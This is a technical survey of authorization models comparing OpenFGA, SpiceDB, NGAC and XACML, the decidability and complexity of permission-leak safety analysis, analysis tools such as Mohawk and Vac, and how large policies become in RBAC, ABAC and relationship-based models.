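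OpenFGA is moving the test from the data to the schema. Nix, in *OpenFGA's Move to Weighted Graph Resolution*, announces that it will reject any schema whose recursion passes through "and" or "but not". For now it falls back on an older algorithm, with a depth limit of 25, and there is no date for the final change. Nix suggests splitting a recursive relation in two:

```
before:  define member: [user, group#member] but not blocked

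after:   define member: [user, group#member]
         define allowed_member: member but not blocked
```

Applications keep their tuples and check "allowed_member" instead, but the two versions are not equivalent. Suppose the group North blocks Ana, and North's members are members of Sales. Before the change, Ana is not a member of North, so she isn't a member of Sales. Afterwards, she counts as a "member" of both, and since Sales doesn't block her, she becomes an "allowed_member" of Sales. An administrator who follows the advice has to find such cases and copy the blocks to the parent groups.

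The equations have a smallest solution even with recursion through "and", so rejecting such recursion is stricter than they require. Nix's description also seems to cover the folder rule with organizations from OpenFGA's documentation. If that rule were split in the same way, it would check only the organization of the folder Ana asks for, and no longer those of the folders above it.

### What SpiceDB and OpenFGA add

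The original rewrites have no access to the time, the amount of a payment or the recipient of a file. When OpenFGA introduced conditions on tuples, it explained that a department or region can be a relationship, but that an IP address or a maximum transfer can't easily be one. The two systems now offer these extensions:

| Extension | OpenFGA | SpiceDB |
|---|---|---|
| Test on a tuple | condition | caveat, or an expiry time |
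| Tuple for all users | user:* | user:* |
| User must qualify through every linked object | no operator | .all |
| Data in the request | values for conditions, and whole tuples | values for caveats |

Ibrahim and Li point out that conditions do not extend the set operations. A condition only determines whether a tuple counts as present in a particular check, and the equations then apply to the tuples that remain. For P2, a tuple that lets Ana send files could carry the condition that the recipient's domain is on the approved list, and the enforcement point would include the domain in its request. But each condition sees only the values on its own tuple and those in the request. It cannot compare a clearance on one tuple with a sensitivity on another. The schema can do this part of P2 with links instead, if each security level is an object whose "cleared" users include those of the level above:

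```
type level:     define cleared: [user] or cleared from above
type document:  define can_send: analyst from firm and cleared from sensitivity
                                 and team_user
```

This one permission covers P1, the first half of P2 and P3.

OpenFGA also accepts contextual tuples. Its guide *Use Token Claims As Contextual Tuples* describes these as relationships that the application sends with a check and does not store. If Ana's login token lists her teams, the application can send those memberships with the check. The enforcement point must control these tuples, because an agent that could add its own could make Ana a member of any team.

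SpiceDB's .all can express a rule that path conditions cannot, that every team that owns a folder is one of Ana's. AuthZed's *Schema Language* warns that it can be slow, since the system has to load every linked object. An OpenFGA author can get the same effect with a wildcard and exclusion, if "owning_team" links each folder to its teams:

```
type team:    define everyone: [user:*]
              define outsider: everyone but not member
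type folder:  define in_all: member from owning_team
                             but not outsider from owning_team
```

Each team then needs a tuple that puts user:* in "everyone". If an administrator forgets it for one team, that team's set of outsiders is empty, and the rule lets in people who don't belong to the team. So .all adds little expressive power, but it prevents this mistake.

SpiceDB's operator precedence can also cause mistakes. SpiceDB applies union before intersection, so "reader + writer & admin" means "(reader + writer) & admin", which denies access to a reader who is not an administrator. AuthZed recommends using parentheses.

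### Access to every object of a type

Oso, a competing vendor, makes two objections in *Google Zanzibar Isn't Flexible*. One is that Zanzibar defines relations when applications need permissions, so designers invent odd relations such as "can_delete". This is mostly a matter of naming. SpiceDB has a separate keyword for permissions, and in OpenFGA a relation without square brackets is always computed, so nobody can assign it directly.

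Oso's other objection is that no tuple can give an administrator access to all documents, including future ones. A wildcard can replace the user in a tuple but not the object. The equations confirm that rewrites can't make up for this. A new document with no tuples has no direct users and no links to follow, so all its sets are empty, and combining empty sets with "or", "and" or "but not" gives another empty set. In Datalog, by contrast, one rule is enough:

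```
can_edit(U, D) :- admin(U), document(D).
```

The usual workaround, which AuthZed documents, is to add a root object called "platform". Administrators hold a relation to the platform, every top-level object links to it, and everything below inherits the administrators' access. A firm with 20 top-level folders needs 20 links, however many documents the folders contain. With OpenFGA, the enforcement point could instead send the link as a contextual tuple with every check, which avoids storing it.

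The objection is therefore correct about the language but matters little in practice, as long as the software always creates the link. If a link is missing, administrators lose access to that folder, and somebody will probably notice. A missing link is riskier when the schema refuses anyone who is "banned from platform", because a folder without the link has no banned users, and a banned person who holds some other permission there can still get in.

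## How does NIST's Next Generation Access Control compare with XACML?

Next Generation Access Control (NGAC) also stores relationships in a graph, but it has no schema to define which paths count. One fixed rule applies to every graph, and administrators express a policy by choosing the nodes and edges. XACML instead uses written rules with conditions on attributes. NGAC grew out of the Policy Machine, a project that NIST began in 2003, the same year as XACML's first version. *Policy Machine* (Ferraiolo, Gavrila and Jansen, 2015) describes the project in detail.

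*A Comparison of Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Standards* (Ferraiolo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2016) is the main comparison of NGAC and XACML. *Extensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) and Next Generation Access Control (NGAC)* (2016) refines an earlier draft. Ferraiolo belonged to the NGAC working group, so NIST sent drafts to outside reviewers.

### One rule for every graph

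In NGAC, an attribute is a container. The sales team is a user attribute that contains people, and the folder Bids is an object attribute that contains documents. A policy class is a top-level container for one kind of policy, such as rules about folders or secrecy.

An assignment, x → y, puts x inside y, along with everything x contains. An association links a user attribute to another attribute and lists the rights that it carries. This graph has two policy classes, in capitals:

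```
Ana → Sales      Ana → Cleared-confidential → Cleared-internal → Cleared-public
Dev → Sales      Dev → Cleared-public
                 Ben → Cleared-confidential

document 17 → Drafts → Bids → Clients → FOLDERS
document 17 → Internal → SECRECY

Sales            --{read, send}--  Clients
Cleared-internal --{read, send}--  Internal
```

The rule for privileges is:

```
user u has right r over element e  iff
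  for every policy class c that contains e,
  there is an association  ua --R-- at  such that
  u is in ua,  r ∈ R,  e is in at or is at itself,  and at is in c
```

One association is enough within a class, but every class that contains the document must agree:

| Person | FOLDERS | SECRECY | May send document 17? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes, through Sales | yes, through Cleared-internal | yes |
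| Ben | no | yes, through Cleared-internal | no |
| Dev | yes, through Sales | no | no |

If nobody had labelled document 17 "Internal", only the FOLDERS policy class would apply, and Dev could send it. A document in no policy class would be open to everyone, because a condition that must hold "for every policy class" is trivially true when there are none to check. NGAC prevents this by requiring every object to be in at least one class.

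### From privileges to decisions

A request comes from a process, such as Ana's agent. NGAC translates the operation and its arguments into a list of rights that the user must hold. The firm could define send_file so that Ana's request becomes:

```
(call, send_file tool)   (send, document 17)   (deliver, partner's domain)
```

If analysts have the right to call the tool and to deliver to anything in the container "Approved domains", these three checks cover P1, P2 and P3. Because the checks are separate, they cannot require that the team that owns the folder is also the team that looks after the partner firm.

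NGAC then checks for prohibitions. A prohibition denies a user, a group of users or a single process rights over a container or over everything outside it. Prohibitions always override privileges, so NGAC resolves conflicts as deny-overrides does.

The last element of the model is the obligation, which changes the graph after a matching event. This one expresses P4:

```
when process p reads an object in Confidential
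do   deny p the right to deliver to anything in Outside domains
```

Here "Outside domains" includes the approved ones. The prohibition applies only to that process, so Ana can still send files through another process. The prohibition prevents a leak only if NGAC controls every channel between the two processes, including the clipboard, which NGAC treats as an object.

### XACML's rules and its four decisions

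An XACML rule has an effect (permit or deny), a target and a condition. The target is a simple test of whether the rule is relevant, while the condition can compare attributes or calculate with them. Policies group rules, and policy sets group policies. Each policy and policy set has its own target and combining algorithm.

Under OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017), a rule returns its effect, Permit or Deny, if its target matches and its condition is true. It returns NotApplicable if either test fails, and Indeterminate if an error prevents evaluation. Some algorithms also track whether a rule with an error could have returned Permit or Deny.

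Suppose a policy has two rules, "permit analysts" and "deny confidential documents". The result depends on the combining algorithm:

| Situation | Deny-overrides | Permit-overrides | Deny-unless-permit | Permit-unless-deny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst, internal document | Permit | Permit | Permit | Permit |
| Analyst, confidential document | Deny | Permit | Permit | Deny |
| Analyst, error in reading the label | Indeterminate | Permit | Permit | Permit |
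| Not an analyst, internal document | NotApplicable | NotApplicable | Deny | Permit |

First-applicable gives the same results as deny-overrides here if the deny rule comes first. Another algorithm, only-one-applicable, combines whole policies and returns Indeterminate if more than one applies.

Deny-overrides is the only algorithm in the table that does not permit the request when the label is unreadable. This protection works only if the policy marks the label as required. Otherwise, XACML treats a missing label as no match and returns Permit. OASIS warns that deny rules can fail in this way when someone suppresses an attribute.

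The enforcement point also needs a rule for handling NotApplicable, which can easily arise, as a medical policy by Ferraiolo and colleagues shows. They intend doctors to have access to records in their own ward, but the printed rules only deny access from other wards, deny writing by interns, and permit doctors to use the records of critical patients. No rule applies when a doctor requests the record of a noncritical patient in the same ward, so an enforcement point that grants access only on Permit would refuse the request.

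### Which policies each can express

XACML handles numbers and time better than NGAC. It can add a credit limit to an account balance, or allow changes to tax returns only between 08:00 and 18:00. NGAC has no environment attributes and cannot do arithmetic on containers, so for such rules it would need the kind of outside program that Fuchs objects to.

NGAC can compare attribute values only if an administrator lists the matching values. For example, an XACML policy can require a doctor and a record to be in the same ward with one condition that compares two attributes, while an NGAC policy needs an association for each ward.

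NGAC's supporters claim that it can express all the traditional kinds of policy. The constructions vary in how much of the model they use:

| Policy | Construction in NGAC | Needs obligations? |
|---|---|---|
| Discretionary | Each user gets a home container and the right to share its contents | no |
| Roles and role hierarchies | Roles are user attributes, and permissions are associations | no |
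| Mandatory | Associations set limits for each user, and prohibitions restrict a process after it reads | yes |
| History-based separation of duty | Performing one action creates a prohibition on another | yes |

Ferraiolo and colleagues write out the constructions for discretionary and mandatory access control, but refer to an annex of a draft NGAC standard for the full RBAC standard. They show that NGAC can enforce these policies but give no state-matching reductions.

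Role activation takes extra work in NGAC. A process has all of its user's attributes, so Ana cannot simply start her agent with only the analyst role. NIST notes that an earlier version of the Policy Machine activated attributes before each request, but it had no prohibitions or obligations. In the current model, restricting a single process requires a prohibition that only an obligation can create.

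In the mandatory construction, a user with Top Secret clearance can start a process that writes to Secret files. Once that process reads a Top Secret file, an obligation stops it from writing to anything outside the Top Secret container. Ferraiolo and colleagues' XACML version compares the document's label with the user's clearance, so this user can never write to a Secret file. (Their pseudocode also compares the level names as strings. Alphabetically, "Unclassified" comes after "Top-Secret", so a real policy should use numbers.)

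They conclude that XACML is "arguably incapable" of enforcing many policies against leaks, because it does not distinguish a process from its user. This is too strong, because XACML rules can compare a process's label with the document's if the application gives each process its own label, as ABACα does for subjects. XACML does lack a built-in way to change the label after a read. Its own "obligations" are instructions to the enforcement point, such as adding a watermark, and don't change the stored attributes.

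The claim that XACML cannot express certain history-based policies also needs qualifying, because it can express them if the enforcement point's memory counts as part of the system. OASIS's *XACML v3.0 Separation of Duties Version 1.0* (2024) uses obligations to make the enforcement point keep records of past actions. If Alice raises a purchase order, the enforcement point records that and includes it in every later request about the order, so a rule can stop her from approving it. But the records belong to individual resources, so a record that the agent read one confidential file would not be included in a request to send document 17. P4 would need a further extension, or a design that treats the agent's session as a resource.

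### Who can reach document 17?

NGAC can answer this question by searching the graph. The search goes up from document 17 and finds the association with Clients, which gives Ana and Dev the right to send the document under FOLDERS, and the association with Internal, which gives Ana and Ben that right under SECRECY. Only Ana has the right under both, so the search then checks whether a prohibition applies to her. An access list is faster for reviewing one object and RBAC is faster for reviewing one user, but Ferraiolo and colleagues point out that NGAC can do both reviews efficiently.

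They argue, citing Biswas and colleagues on the difficulty of reviewing formulas, that XACML can do neither efficiently. But a firm with 5,000 employees whose attributes are on file can submit one request per employee instead of searching through every combination of attribute values. This is slower than NGAC's search but not exponential, and the answer holds only for the time and other circumstances given in the requests.

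### Who may change the policy?

NGAC treats a change to the graph as another access request. To give a team read access to Clients, an administrator needs the rights to create associations from the team, to create associations to Clients, and to grant read access there. Administrators get these rights through associations too, starting from a single superuser.

Several changes can be grouped into one transaction that either succeeds completely or has no effect, so an administrator could transfer control of document 17 from Ana to Ben in a single step. ARBAC97 could not do this.

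The privilege rule can, however, grant access that administrators did not intend. Suppose Ana shares document 17 with Dev through a direct association while the document is only in FOLDERS, and someone later labels it "Internal". The document is now in both classes, and the old association satisfies the rule for SECRECY as well, so Dev can read it despite having only public clearance. Ferraiolo and colleagues give an example with the same structure and say that the second class blocks access, but their rule as printed allows it. It is safer to put document 17 in a container called "Shared with Dev" that is only in FOLDERS, and to associate Dev with that container.

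XACML leaves most administration to separate software. An optional extension lets administrators delegate policy writing. In one example, an administrator authorizes John, who authorizes Jessica, who lets Carol read medical records. The system accepts Jessica's policy because it can trace her authority back to the administrator, and ignores an identical policy from Jeff, whose authority it cannot trace. According to Ferraiolo and colleagues, the extension does not control changes to existing policies or the assignment of attributes. XACML can therefore check Ana's clearance without controlling who set it.

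### Cost of a decision

NGAC's reference implementation keeps the graph in memory and decides a request in time proportional to the part of the graph relevant to the user. For XACML, Ferraiolo and colleagues cite tests in which loading policies was the slowest step, especially with more than 100 policies. They know of no formal analysis of XACML's decision process and don't time the two systems against each other. XACML systems can also cache policies and decisions, so the evidence doesn't show how large NGAC's advantage is in practice.

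### Attributes or relationships?

NGAC is better described as a relationship-based model than an attribute-based one, because its decisions depend on a fixed pattern of path that goes from the user up through containers, across one association, and down to the object. The containers usually represent attributes such as jobs, clearances and projects, which fits Ferraiolo and Chandramouli's description of NGAC, in an interview with Active Cyber, as a standard based on the attributes of entities. Its reliance on paths explains why NGAC handles P3 at any folder depth but has trouble with numbers.

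Administrators have to build other patterns out of containers. To share Ben's calendar with friends of friends, they can create a container for each person's friends and put Cara's and Dev's containers inside one called "Ben's friends of friends". If everyone has such containers, ending Cara and Ana's friendship takes four changes, compared with two for attribute chaining and seven for composite attributes. Ana keeps her access because she is still in Dev's container, so the system doesn't need to store whole paths.

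### The standards today

The current NGAC standard is *Information technology* (2020) from INCITS, a US standards body. It combines the material of three earlier, overlapping standards in one document. INCITS reaffirmed it in July 2025.

XACML 3.0 dates from 2013, and OASIS published a corrected version in 2017. In February 2026, the OASIS committee released a draft successor, *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), which separates the language from XML. OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 4.0* (2026), also a draft, defines ACAL's XML form, and a third draft defines a JSON form. ACAL keeps XACML's four decisions, combining algorithms and arithmetic on attributes, so it preserves XACML's main advantages over NGAC.

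## Can one decide whether permissions will ever leak?

NGAC's graph search finds everyone who can send document 17 today. That answer may change when somebody joins a team, moves a folder or relabels a document. Safety analysis is the problem of deciding whether a given person could ever get a given permission, starting from the present state and allowing for every change that users and administrators are allowed to make. Cedar's solver instead compares fixed policies over all possible data, whether or not anyone could produce that data.

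*A Theory Based on Security Analysis for Comparing the Expressive Power of Access Control Models* (Tripunitara, 2005) uses an argument from Jones to explain why people need a program to check this. A security aim is a condition that should always hold, such as "no outsider can send our files", but designers define a system by what each command does. The combined effect of many commands is hard to foresee, even though each command is easy to understand.

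The answer also depends on whom the analyst trusts. Owners can give away their own files, so nearly every system is unsafe if nobody is trusted. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976), which first formulated the safety problem, suggests deleting reliable people from the access matrix before the test. *Towards Formal Verification of Role-Based Access Control Policies* (Jha, Li and colleagues) instead uses a list of trusted principals and assumes that nobody on it changes the protection state. If Ana's agent can call a tool that shares folders, the agent can change the protection state, so a cautious analyst would leave it off the list.

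### How an intern becomes a release officer

Under ARBAC97, an administrator can assign a role only to users who meet a precondition, which may require some roles and exclude others. Revoking a role has no precondition. Suppose the firm has a role called "release officer", whose members may send files to any domain, and wants to keep interns out of it. Ben is an intern, and these are the rules:

```
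team lead  may assign  project member   to an intern
team lead  may assign  release officer  to a project member who is not an intern
HR         may revoke  intern           from anyone
```

The following sequence obeys all of them:

| Change | Why the rules allow it | Ben's roles afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A team lead makes Ben a project member for the summer | Ben is an intern | intern, project member |
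| HR revokes "intern" when the internship ends | no precondition | project member |
| A team lead makes Ben a release officer | Ben is a project member and not an intern | project member, release officer |

Ben has left the firm and can now send its files anywhere. Each change looks harmless, and the one that makes this possible is a revocation, which people usually consider safe. A review of Ben's permissions before the last change would find nothing wrong.

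If the analyst puts HR on the trusted list, the result of the analysis is that Ben can never become a release officer, because nobody else can revoke "intern". This result holds only if HR never ends Ben's internship. A better repair is to make the second rule also require the role "employee".

### A Turing machine in an access matrix

With three roles, Ben has only eight possible sets of roles, and a program can try them all. The access matrices of Harrison and colleagues can grow without limit, because commands can create new subjects and objects. No algorithm can decide safety for every such system.

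The proof builds a system that imitates an arbitrary Turing machine, a simple model of a computer with a finite set of internal states and an endless tape of cells. At each step the machine reads the symbol in one cell, overwrites it, moves one cell left or right, and may change its state. No algorithm can decide, for every such machine, whether it will ever reach its final state.

Each tape cell becomes a subject. Rights are only names, so they can stand for symbols and states. Here the tape contains W, X, Y and Z, and the machine is at the second cell in state q:

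| | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **s1** | W | own | | |
| **s2** | | X, q | own | |
| **s3** | | | Y | own |
| **s4** | | | | Z, end |

Each subject has its cell's symbol as a right over itself. The right "own" links a cell to the next one, and "end" marks the last cell so far. Suppose that when the machine reads X in state q, it writes Y, moves left and goes into state p. The matching command is:

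```
command move_qX(s, s')
  if   own ∈ M[s, s']  and  q ∈ M[s', s']  and  X ∈ M[s', s']
  then delete q from M[s', s']
       delete X from M[s', s']
       enter p into M[s, s]
       enter Y into M[s', s']
```

The conditions hold only for s1 and s2, so the command turns X into Y in the second cell and puts p in the first. Rightward moves work the same way. If the machine moves past s4, a command creates a subject s5, makes s4 its owner and moves "end" to s5.

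At most one command can run at any moment, so the matrix reproduces the machine's steps exactly. The right that stands for the final state appears somewhere in the matrix if and only if the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that decided safety for every system could therefore also decide whether any given Turing machine reaches its final state, which is impossible. Harrison and colleagues add that if the commands imitate a universal Turing machine, which can run any other machine's program, no algorithm can decide safety for all starting matrices, even though the set of commands is fixed.

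It may still be possible to prove that a particular system is safe. Harrison and colleagues compare the situation with grammars, where no algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, but language designers can prove that their own is not.

The 1976 definition counts a leak whenever a command enters a right into a cell that lacked it just before. If an administrator revokes Ben's read access and later restores it, that counts as a leak, even though Ben has only regained access he had at the start. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, think that Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman probably meant a cell that lacked the right at the start. Safety is undecidable under both definitions.

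### Limits on creation

The construction relies on an unlimited supply of new subjects and on commands that can follow a link from one subject to another and change both. Restrictions that make safety decidable remove one of these two features.

Without create commands, the matrix has a fixed size, so a program could in principle explore every state. But Harrison and colleagues prove that deciding safety is then PSPACE-complete, using the same construction with a tape of limited length. A program can decide safety using memory polynomial in the size of the input, but the problem is at least as hard as every other problem solvable within that limit, and nobody knows a fast method for it. A real computer can store only a limited number of objects, so safety is decidable for it in theory, but the analysis can still be hard.

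Another restriction limits each command to one primitive operation, so a command can create a subject or enter a right, but not both. A new subject therefore starts with no rights to distinguish it, and many new subjects are no more useful than one. Deciding whether a right can leak is then NP-complete. The problem is still hard because a single command can have many conditions. It can require, for example, that k subjects all hold rights over one another, and finding such a group is a well-known hard problem. Tripunitara and Li found that the original proof wrongly ignored deletions, and they supplied a correct one. The result has little practical use because creating a file and becoming its owner takes two operations.

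Sandhu's Schematic Protection Model restricts creation less severely. Tripunitara reports that safety is undecidable for the full model but decidable if creation is acyclic. For instance, users might create projects and projects might create files, but nothing a file creates could lead to a new user, so chains of creation have a limited length.

### Roles as a small memory

ARBAC97 puts no limit on the number of users, but this doesn't matter for the question about Ben. Preconditions depend only on the roles of the person receiving the new role, and the model keeps administrative roles separate, so ordinary assignments never create new administrators. An analyst can therefore ignore changes to everyone else's roles.

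That leaves one set of roles. 100 roles can form about 10³⁰ sets, and Jha and colleagues prove that deciding whether a user can reach a given role is PSPACE-complete. Their proof again encodes a Turing machine with a limited tape, this time in a user's roles. In *Policy Analysis for Administrative Role Based Access Control*, Sasturkar, Yang and colleagues also prove PSPACE-completeness and connect the problem with planning in artificial intelligence. In planning terms, each role assignment is an action with preconditions, and a leak is a plan that reaches the goal.

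Jha and colleagues also identified which features make the problem hard. If nobody can revoke roles, every step adds one, so a sequence that leaks a permission can't be longer than the list of roles. The problem is then NP-complete. If the rules contain no negated preconditions and no mutually exclusive roles, gaining one role never prevents gaining another. A program can then assign roles until it can add no more, which takes linear time. The problem is also easy if assignments have no preconditions, as in Oracle's database, even when some roles exclude each other. The program revokes every role it can and then checks whether someone can assign the target role.

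The analysis can follow Ben's roles alone because administrators are separate from other users. If Ben could get a role that let him assign roles to Cara, the analysis would have to follow Cara's roles too. Ferrara, Madhusudan and Parlato point out in *Policy Analysis for Self-administrated Role-Based Access Control* that the only known method for such policies was to track all users, which produced too many states for a practical tool.

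### Finite attributes and links

The GURA models in Jin's dissertation extend ARBAC97's rules from roles to user attributes. Since roles can be represented as the values of one set-valued attribute, reachability is PSPACE-complete for these models too. Some cases are easier. If each user has only one clearance at a time and the rules for changing it depend only on its current value, a program can build a graph with a node for each level and an arrow for each permitted change, then search for a path from "public" to "confidential".

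If the rules can also test other attributes, then even without negation, deciding whether permissions will ever leak becomes hard for single-valued attributes, though it stays easy for set-valued ones. This is because assigning a new value to a single-valued attribute erases the old one. If Ana must be in the sales department to join a project and in the legal department to get a clearance, someone has to move her between the two, and each move can undo a condition that another rule requires.

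ABACα adds subjects and objects to the analysis, and users can create any number of them. Ahmed proves that its safety problem is still decidable, by translating it into a usage-control model with finite attribute domains, where an access can change attributes. The attribute that P4 needs has only two values, so adding it does not by itself make safety undecidable.

Safety stays decidable in these models despite unlimited creation because the attribute domains are finite. Rules can distinguish documents only by their attribute values, and there are finitely many combinations, so many documents with the same values give an attacker no more than one does. The documents also cannot form a Turing machine's tape, because no attribute of a document can identify the next document.

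Entity attributes with an unbounded range would supply that link. A designer could store each cell's neighbour in an attribute called "next". If commands could also change linked objects together, Harrison and colleagues' construction would work again. ABAC needs these same attributes to represent a growing relationship graph. Ahmed also defines an extension of ABACα that can simulate a Turing machine, so the extension's safety problem is undecidable.

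An access matrix is already a relationship graph, in which each right is a labelled edge from a subject to an object. If a relationship-based (ReBAC) model lets administrators define commands that test for edges, create nodes, and add and delete several edges at once, it includes every system in the 1976 model, so its safety problem is also undecidable. An administrative model for ReBAC therefore has to restrict its commands to make safety decidable.

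The trust-management language RT[ ] allows unlimited new members and statements but has no negation, so a new statement can only add members to roles. To find out whether someone could ever join a role, an analyst can therefore check the worst case, in which untrusted parties issue every statement they are allowed to. Li, Mitchell and Winsborough showed that an algorithm can answer such questions efficiently, and Tripunitara uses results for a related language to analyse two schemes for administering roles. Jha and colleagues note, however, that even with very simple rules for change, it can be NP-hard to decide whether everyone who satisfies one combination of roles will always satisfy another.

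### A result for NGAC

*Safety Analysis in the NGAC Model* (Tan, Davies and colleagues, 2025) studies a graph model with a finite supply of possible nodes and one operation per command. It proves that deciding safety is co-NP-complete, so finding a leak is NP-complete. A command can test only for the absence of nodes or edges. If every edge can also be deleted freely, as the paper's algorithm assumes, an attacker can delete whatever blocks a path and then build the path. The hard part is choosing a path on which no two edges exclude each other. The paper shows that this is as hard as colouring a map-like graph with three colours so that neighbours differ. Each node offers a choice of three edges, and exclusions rule out the same choice at neighbouring nodes.

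The theorem covers less than the NGAC standard. The model leaves out policy classes, so Dev, who could reach document 17 under FOLDERS but not under SECRECY, would count as having access. Its definition of access also ignores prohibitions. Tan and colleagues give the example of requiring that only a student may become a teaching assistant, but the model's rules can't directly express this requirement because it involves checking that an edge is present.

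This table gives the difficulty of finding out whether a leak is possible:

| Model | Restriction | Difficulty | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access matrix | none | undecidable | Harrison and colleagues |
| Access matrix | no creation | PSPACE-complete | Harrison and colleagues |
| Access matrix | one operation per command | NP-complete | Tripunitara and Li |
| ARBAC97, user-role assignment | none | PSPACE-complete | Jha and colleagues |
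| ARBAC97, user-role assignment | no revocation | NP-complete | Jha and colleagues |
| ARBAC97, user-role assignment | no negation or exclusive roles | linear time | Jha and colleagues |
| GURA | none | PSPACE-complete | Jin |
| GURA | single-valued attributes, each rule tests only the attribute it changes | polynomial time | Jin |
| GURA | set-valued attributes, no negation | polynomial time | Jin |
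| ABACα | finite domains (built in) | decidable | Ahmed |
| Usage control, checks before access | finite domains | decidable | Ahmed |
| RT[ ] | no negation (built in) | efficient for basic questions | Li, Mitchell and Winsborough |
| Simplified NGAC | finite supply of nodes, one operation per command | NP-complete | Tan and colleagues |

### What analysers achieve

PSPACE-completeness describes the worst case, and many role policies are much easier. Jha and colleagues tested two existing programs: NuSMV, a model checker, which searches the reachable states of a system for violations of a rule, and XSB, a logic-programming system. Before each run they pruned the policy, removing rules that could never apply and rules with no bearing on the role in question. These are three of their seven test cases:

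| Test case | Roles | Rules before pruning | Rules after pruning | NuSMV | XSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handmade, shortest leak takes 22 steps | 16 | 40 | 29 | 0.13 s | 0.05 s |
| Random | 100 | 250 | 20 | 0.94 s | 0.55 s |
| Random | 25 | 79 | 57 | 73 s | out of memory |

The number of rules left after pruning matters more than the number of roles. Without pruning, neither program could solve the case with 100 roles; NuSMV was still running after 30 minutes. The tests ran on an ordinary workstation of the time with 512 megabytes of memory, so they would run faster today. It is less clear how well random policies represent real ones. Jha and colleagues expect that only a few roles in a large organization are relevant to any one question, which would make pruning effective, but they did not test this on a real policy.

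Later tools extended this approach. *Automatic Error Finding in Access-Control Policies* (2010) introduced *Mohawk*, which looks for a sequence of administrative actions that violates a given requirement. Its developers found it orders of magnitude faster than competing tools. *Vac* (2014) prunes a role policy, translates it into a program and runs existing program verifiers on the result. If it finds a leak, it can return the steps that lead to it, which an administrator can use to repair the rules.

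Armando and Ranise (2010), in *Automated Symbolic Analysis of ARBAC-Policies*, address a different limitation, which is that a proof for 150 roles may no longer hold when the firm adds another. Their method works backwards from the goal, using logical formulas instead of listing individual states. For Ben to become a release officer, he must be a project member and not an intern. Since HR can revoke "intern", it is enough that he is a project member, and for that it is enough that he is an intern now. The search stops when it reaches the present state or finds no new conditions. They prove that it always stops, for any finite number of users and roles. To guarantee this, the method limits how rules can use negation. A rule can test that nobody has assigned Ben a role directly, but in general it cannot test that he also lacks every senior role that would include it.

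Tan and colleagues have not yet tested their algorithm for NGAC on real or synthetic data, and their analysis is discouraging because the algorithm goes through every largest possible set of edges that don't exclude each other. If 20 people can each have one of three mutually exclusive attributes, there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, such sets. Pruning might help here too, because each run checks one person and one resource, and the other 19 people's attributes don't affect the result.

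## How much larger does a policy become in a different model?

Analysis takes longer as the number of rules grows, and that number can change enormously when a firm rewrites the same policy in another model. Succinctness measures this difference. If P is a set of allowed requests, let size_A(P) be the size of the smallest policy in model A that allows exactly P. Model A is more succinct than model B on a series of policies P₁, P₂, P₃, ... if both can express them all but the smallest versions grow faster in B:

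```
size_A(Pₙ)  grows slowly, for example like n
size_B(Pₙ)  grows faster, for example like n² (a quadratic gap) or 2ⁿ (an exponential gap)
```

Each of two models can be more succinct than the other on different policies.

Rules and stored data need to be counted separately. RBAC has one fixed rule and keeps everything else in its role tables, so counting only rules would make it look like the most succinct model. Garrison and Lee list required storage among the practical considerations that depend on how one system simulates another. But the comparisons by Tripunitara and Li, by Ahmed and colleagues, and by Masoumzadeh and colleagues mainly establish whether an equivalent policy exists, not how large the smallest one is. The size gaps derived here come from counting arguments about particular policies, so they are not general theorems about RBAC, ABAC and ReBAC.

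### One rule or a thousand roles

Suppose people may read a document if its department, region and project are the same as their own. ABAC needs one rule:

```
may_read(u, o)  iff  dept(u) = dept(o) ∧ region(u) = region(o) ∧ project(u) = project(o)
```

If each of the three attributes has ten possible values, there are 10³ = 1,000 combinations. When every combination belongs to at least one person and at least one document, RBAC needs exactly 1,000 roles. *Minimizing the Number of Roles in Bottom-Up Role-Mining using Maximal Biclique Enumeration* (Tripunitara, 2024) treats a role as a block, which is a set of users and a set of permissions such that every user in the block has every permission in it. If a block contained people with two different combinations, no document could match both, so the block could not include permission to read any document. Each useful role therefore serves a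 single combination. For k attributes with m values each, the number of roles is mᵏ. A role hierarchy doesn't reduce this number, because a role is still a block after we add the users and permissions it gains by inheritance.

This lower bound is proved, but it holds only if every combination occurs. A firm with 300 employees never needs more than 300 roles, since it can give each person their own. Role explosion causes the most trouble when a large firm keeps adding attribute values. An eleventh region could require 100 more roles, while the ABAC rule would stay the same.

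The amount of stored data does not always grow sharply when the number of roles does. With 5,000 employees and 100,000 documents, ABAC stores three values for each, or 315,000 in total. RBAC stores one role assignment for each, or 105,000. RBAC loses this advantage if people can have several values per attribute. Someone who works in three departments, three regions and three projects has nine attribute values but needs 27 of the 1,000 roles.

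RBAC does badly here because any one suitable role is enough for access, so it cannot require three separate matches. An attribute language has the same problem if it can compare attributes only with constants, as in "dept(u) = sales". Each permit rule then covers a block too, so the policy needs 1,000 permit rules. If the language also has deny rules, one general permit rule and 30 deny rules are enough, such as "deny if the user is in sales and the document is not". NGAC needs 30 associations, because the firm can create a policy class for each attribute and NGAC grants access only if every class allows it.

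An RBAC policy need not grow much when translated into ABAC, because a designer can turn the role tables into attributes, as in ABACα.

### One folder rule or thousands of grants

The recursive Datalog version of P3 has three rules, however many folders there are. Suppose the sales team has 20 members and owns Clients, which holds 10,000 documents, each inside five folders. Leaving out the entries for the folders themselves, the models compare as follows:

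| What the system stores | Entries for the documents | New entries to give another team of 20 access to Clients |
|---|---|---|
| Parent links, with a recursive rule | 10,000 | 1 |
| All folders above each document | 50,000 | 1 |
| A grant to the team for each document | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| A grant to each person for each document | 200,000 | 200,000 |

The figures for grants are lower bounds for models that have to name every document, because no one can open a document that no grant names. The stored closure is largest when the folders form a single chain. With 1,000 folders nested this way, 999 parent links become 499,500 ancestor entries. Ordinary folder trees are much shallower, so the closure usually has only a few times as many entries as there are links.

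ABAC also doesn't always have to store the closure. A program can walk through the folder tree, number the documents in the order it reaches them, and give each folder the first and last numbers inside it. A document is then in a folder exactly when its number lies in that folder's range. This takes one or two numbers per item, but the policy language must be able to compare numbers. However, moving a folder can force the program to renumber many documents.

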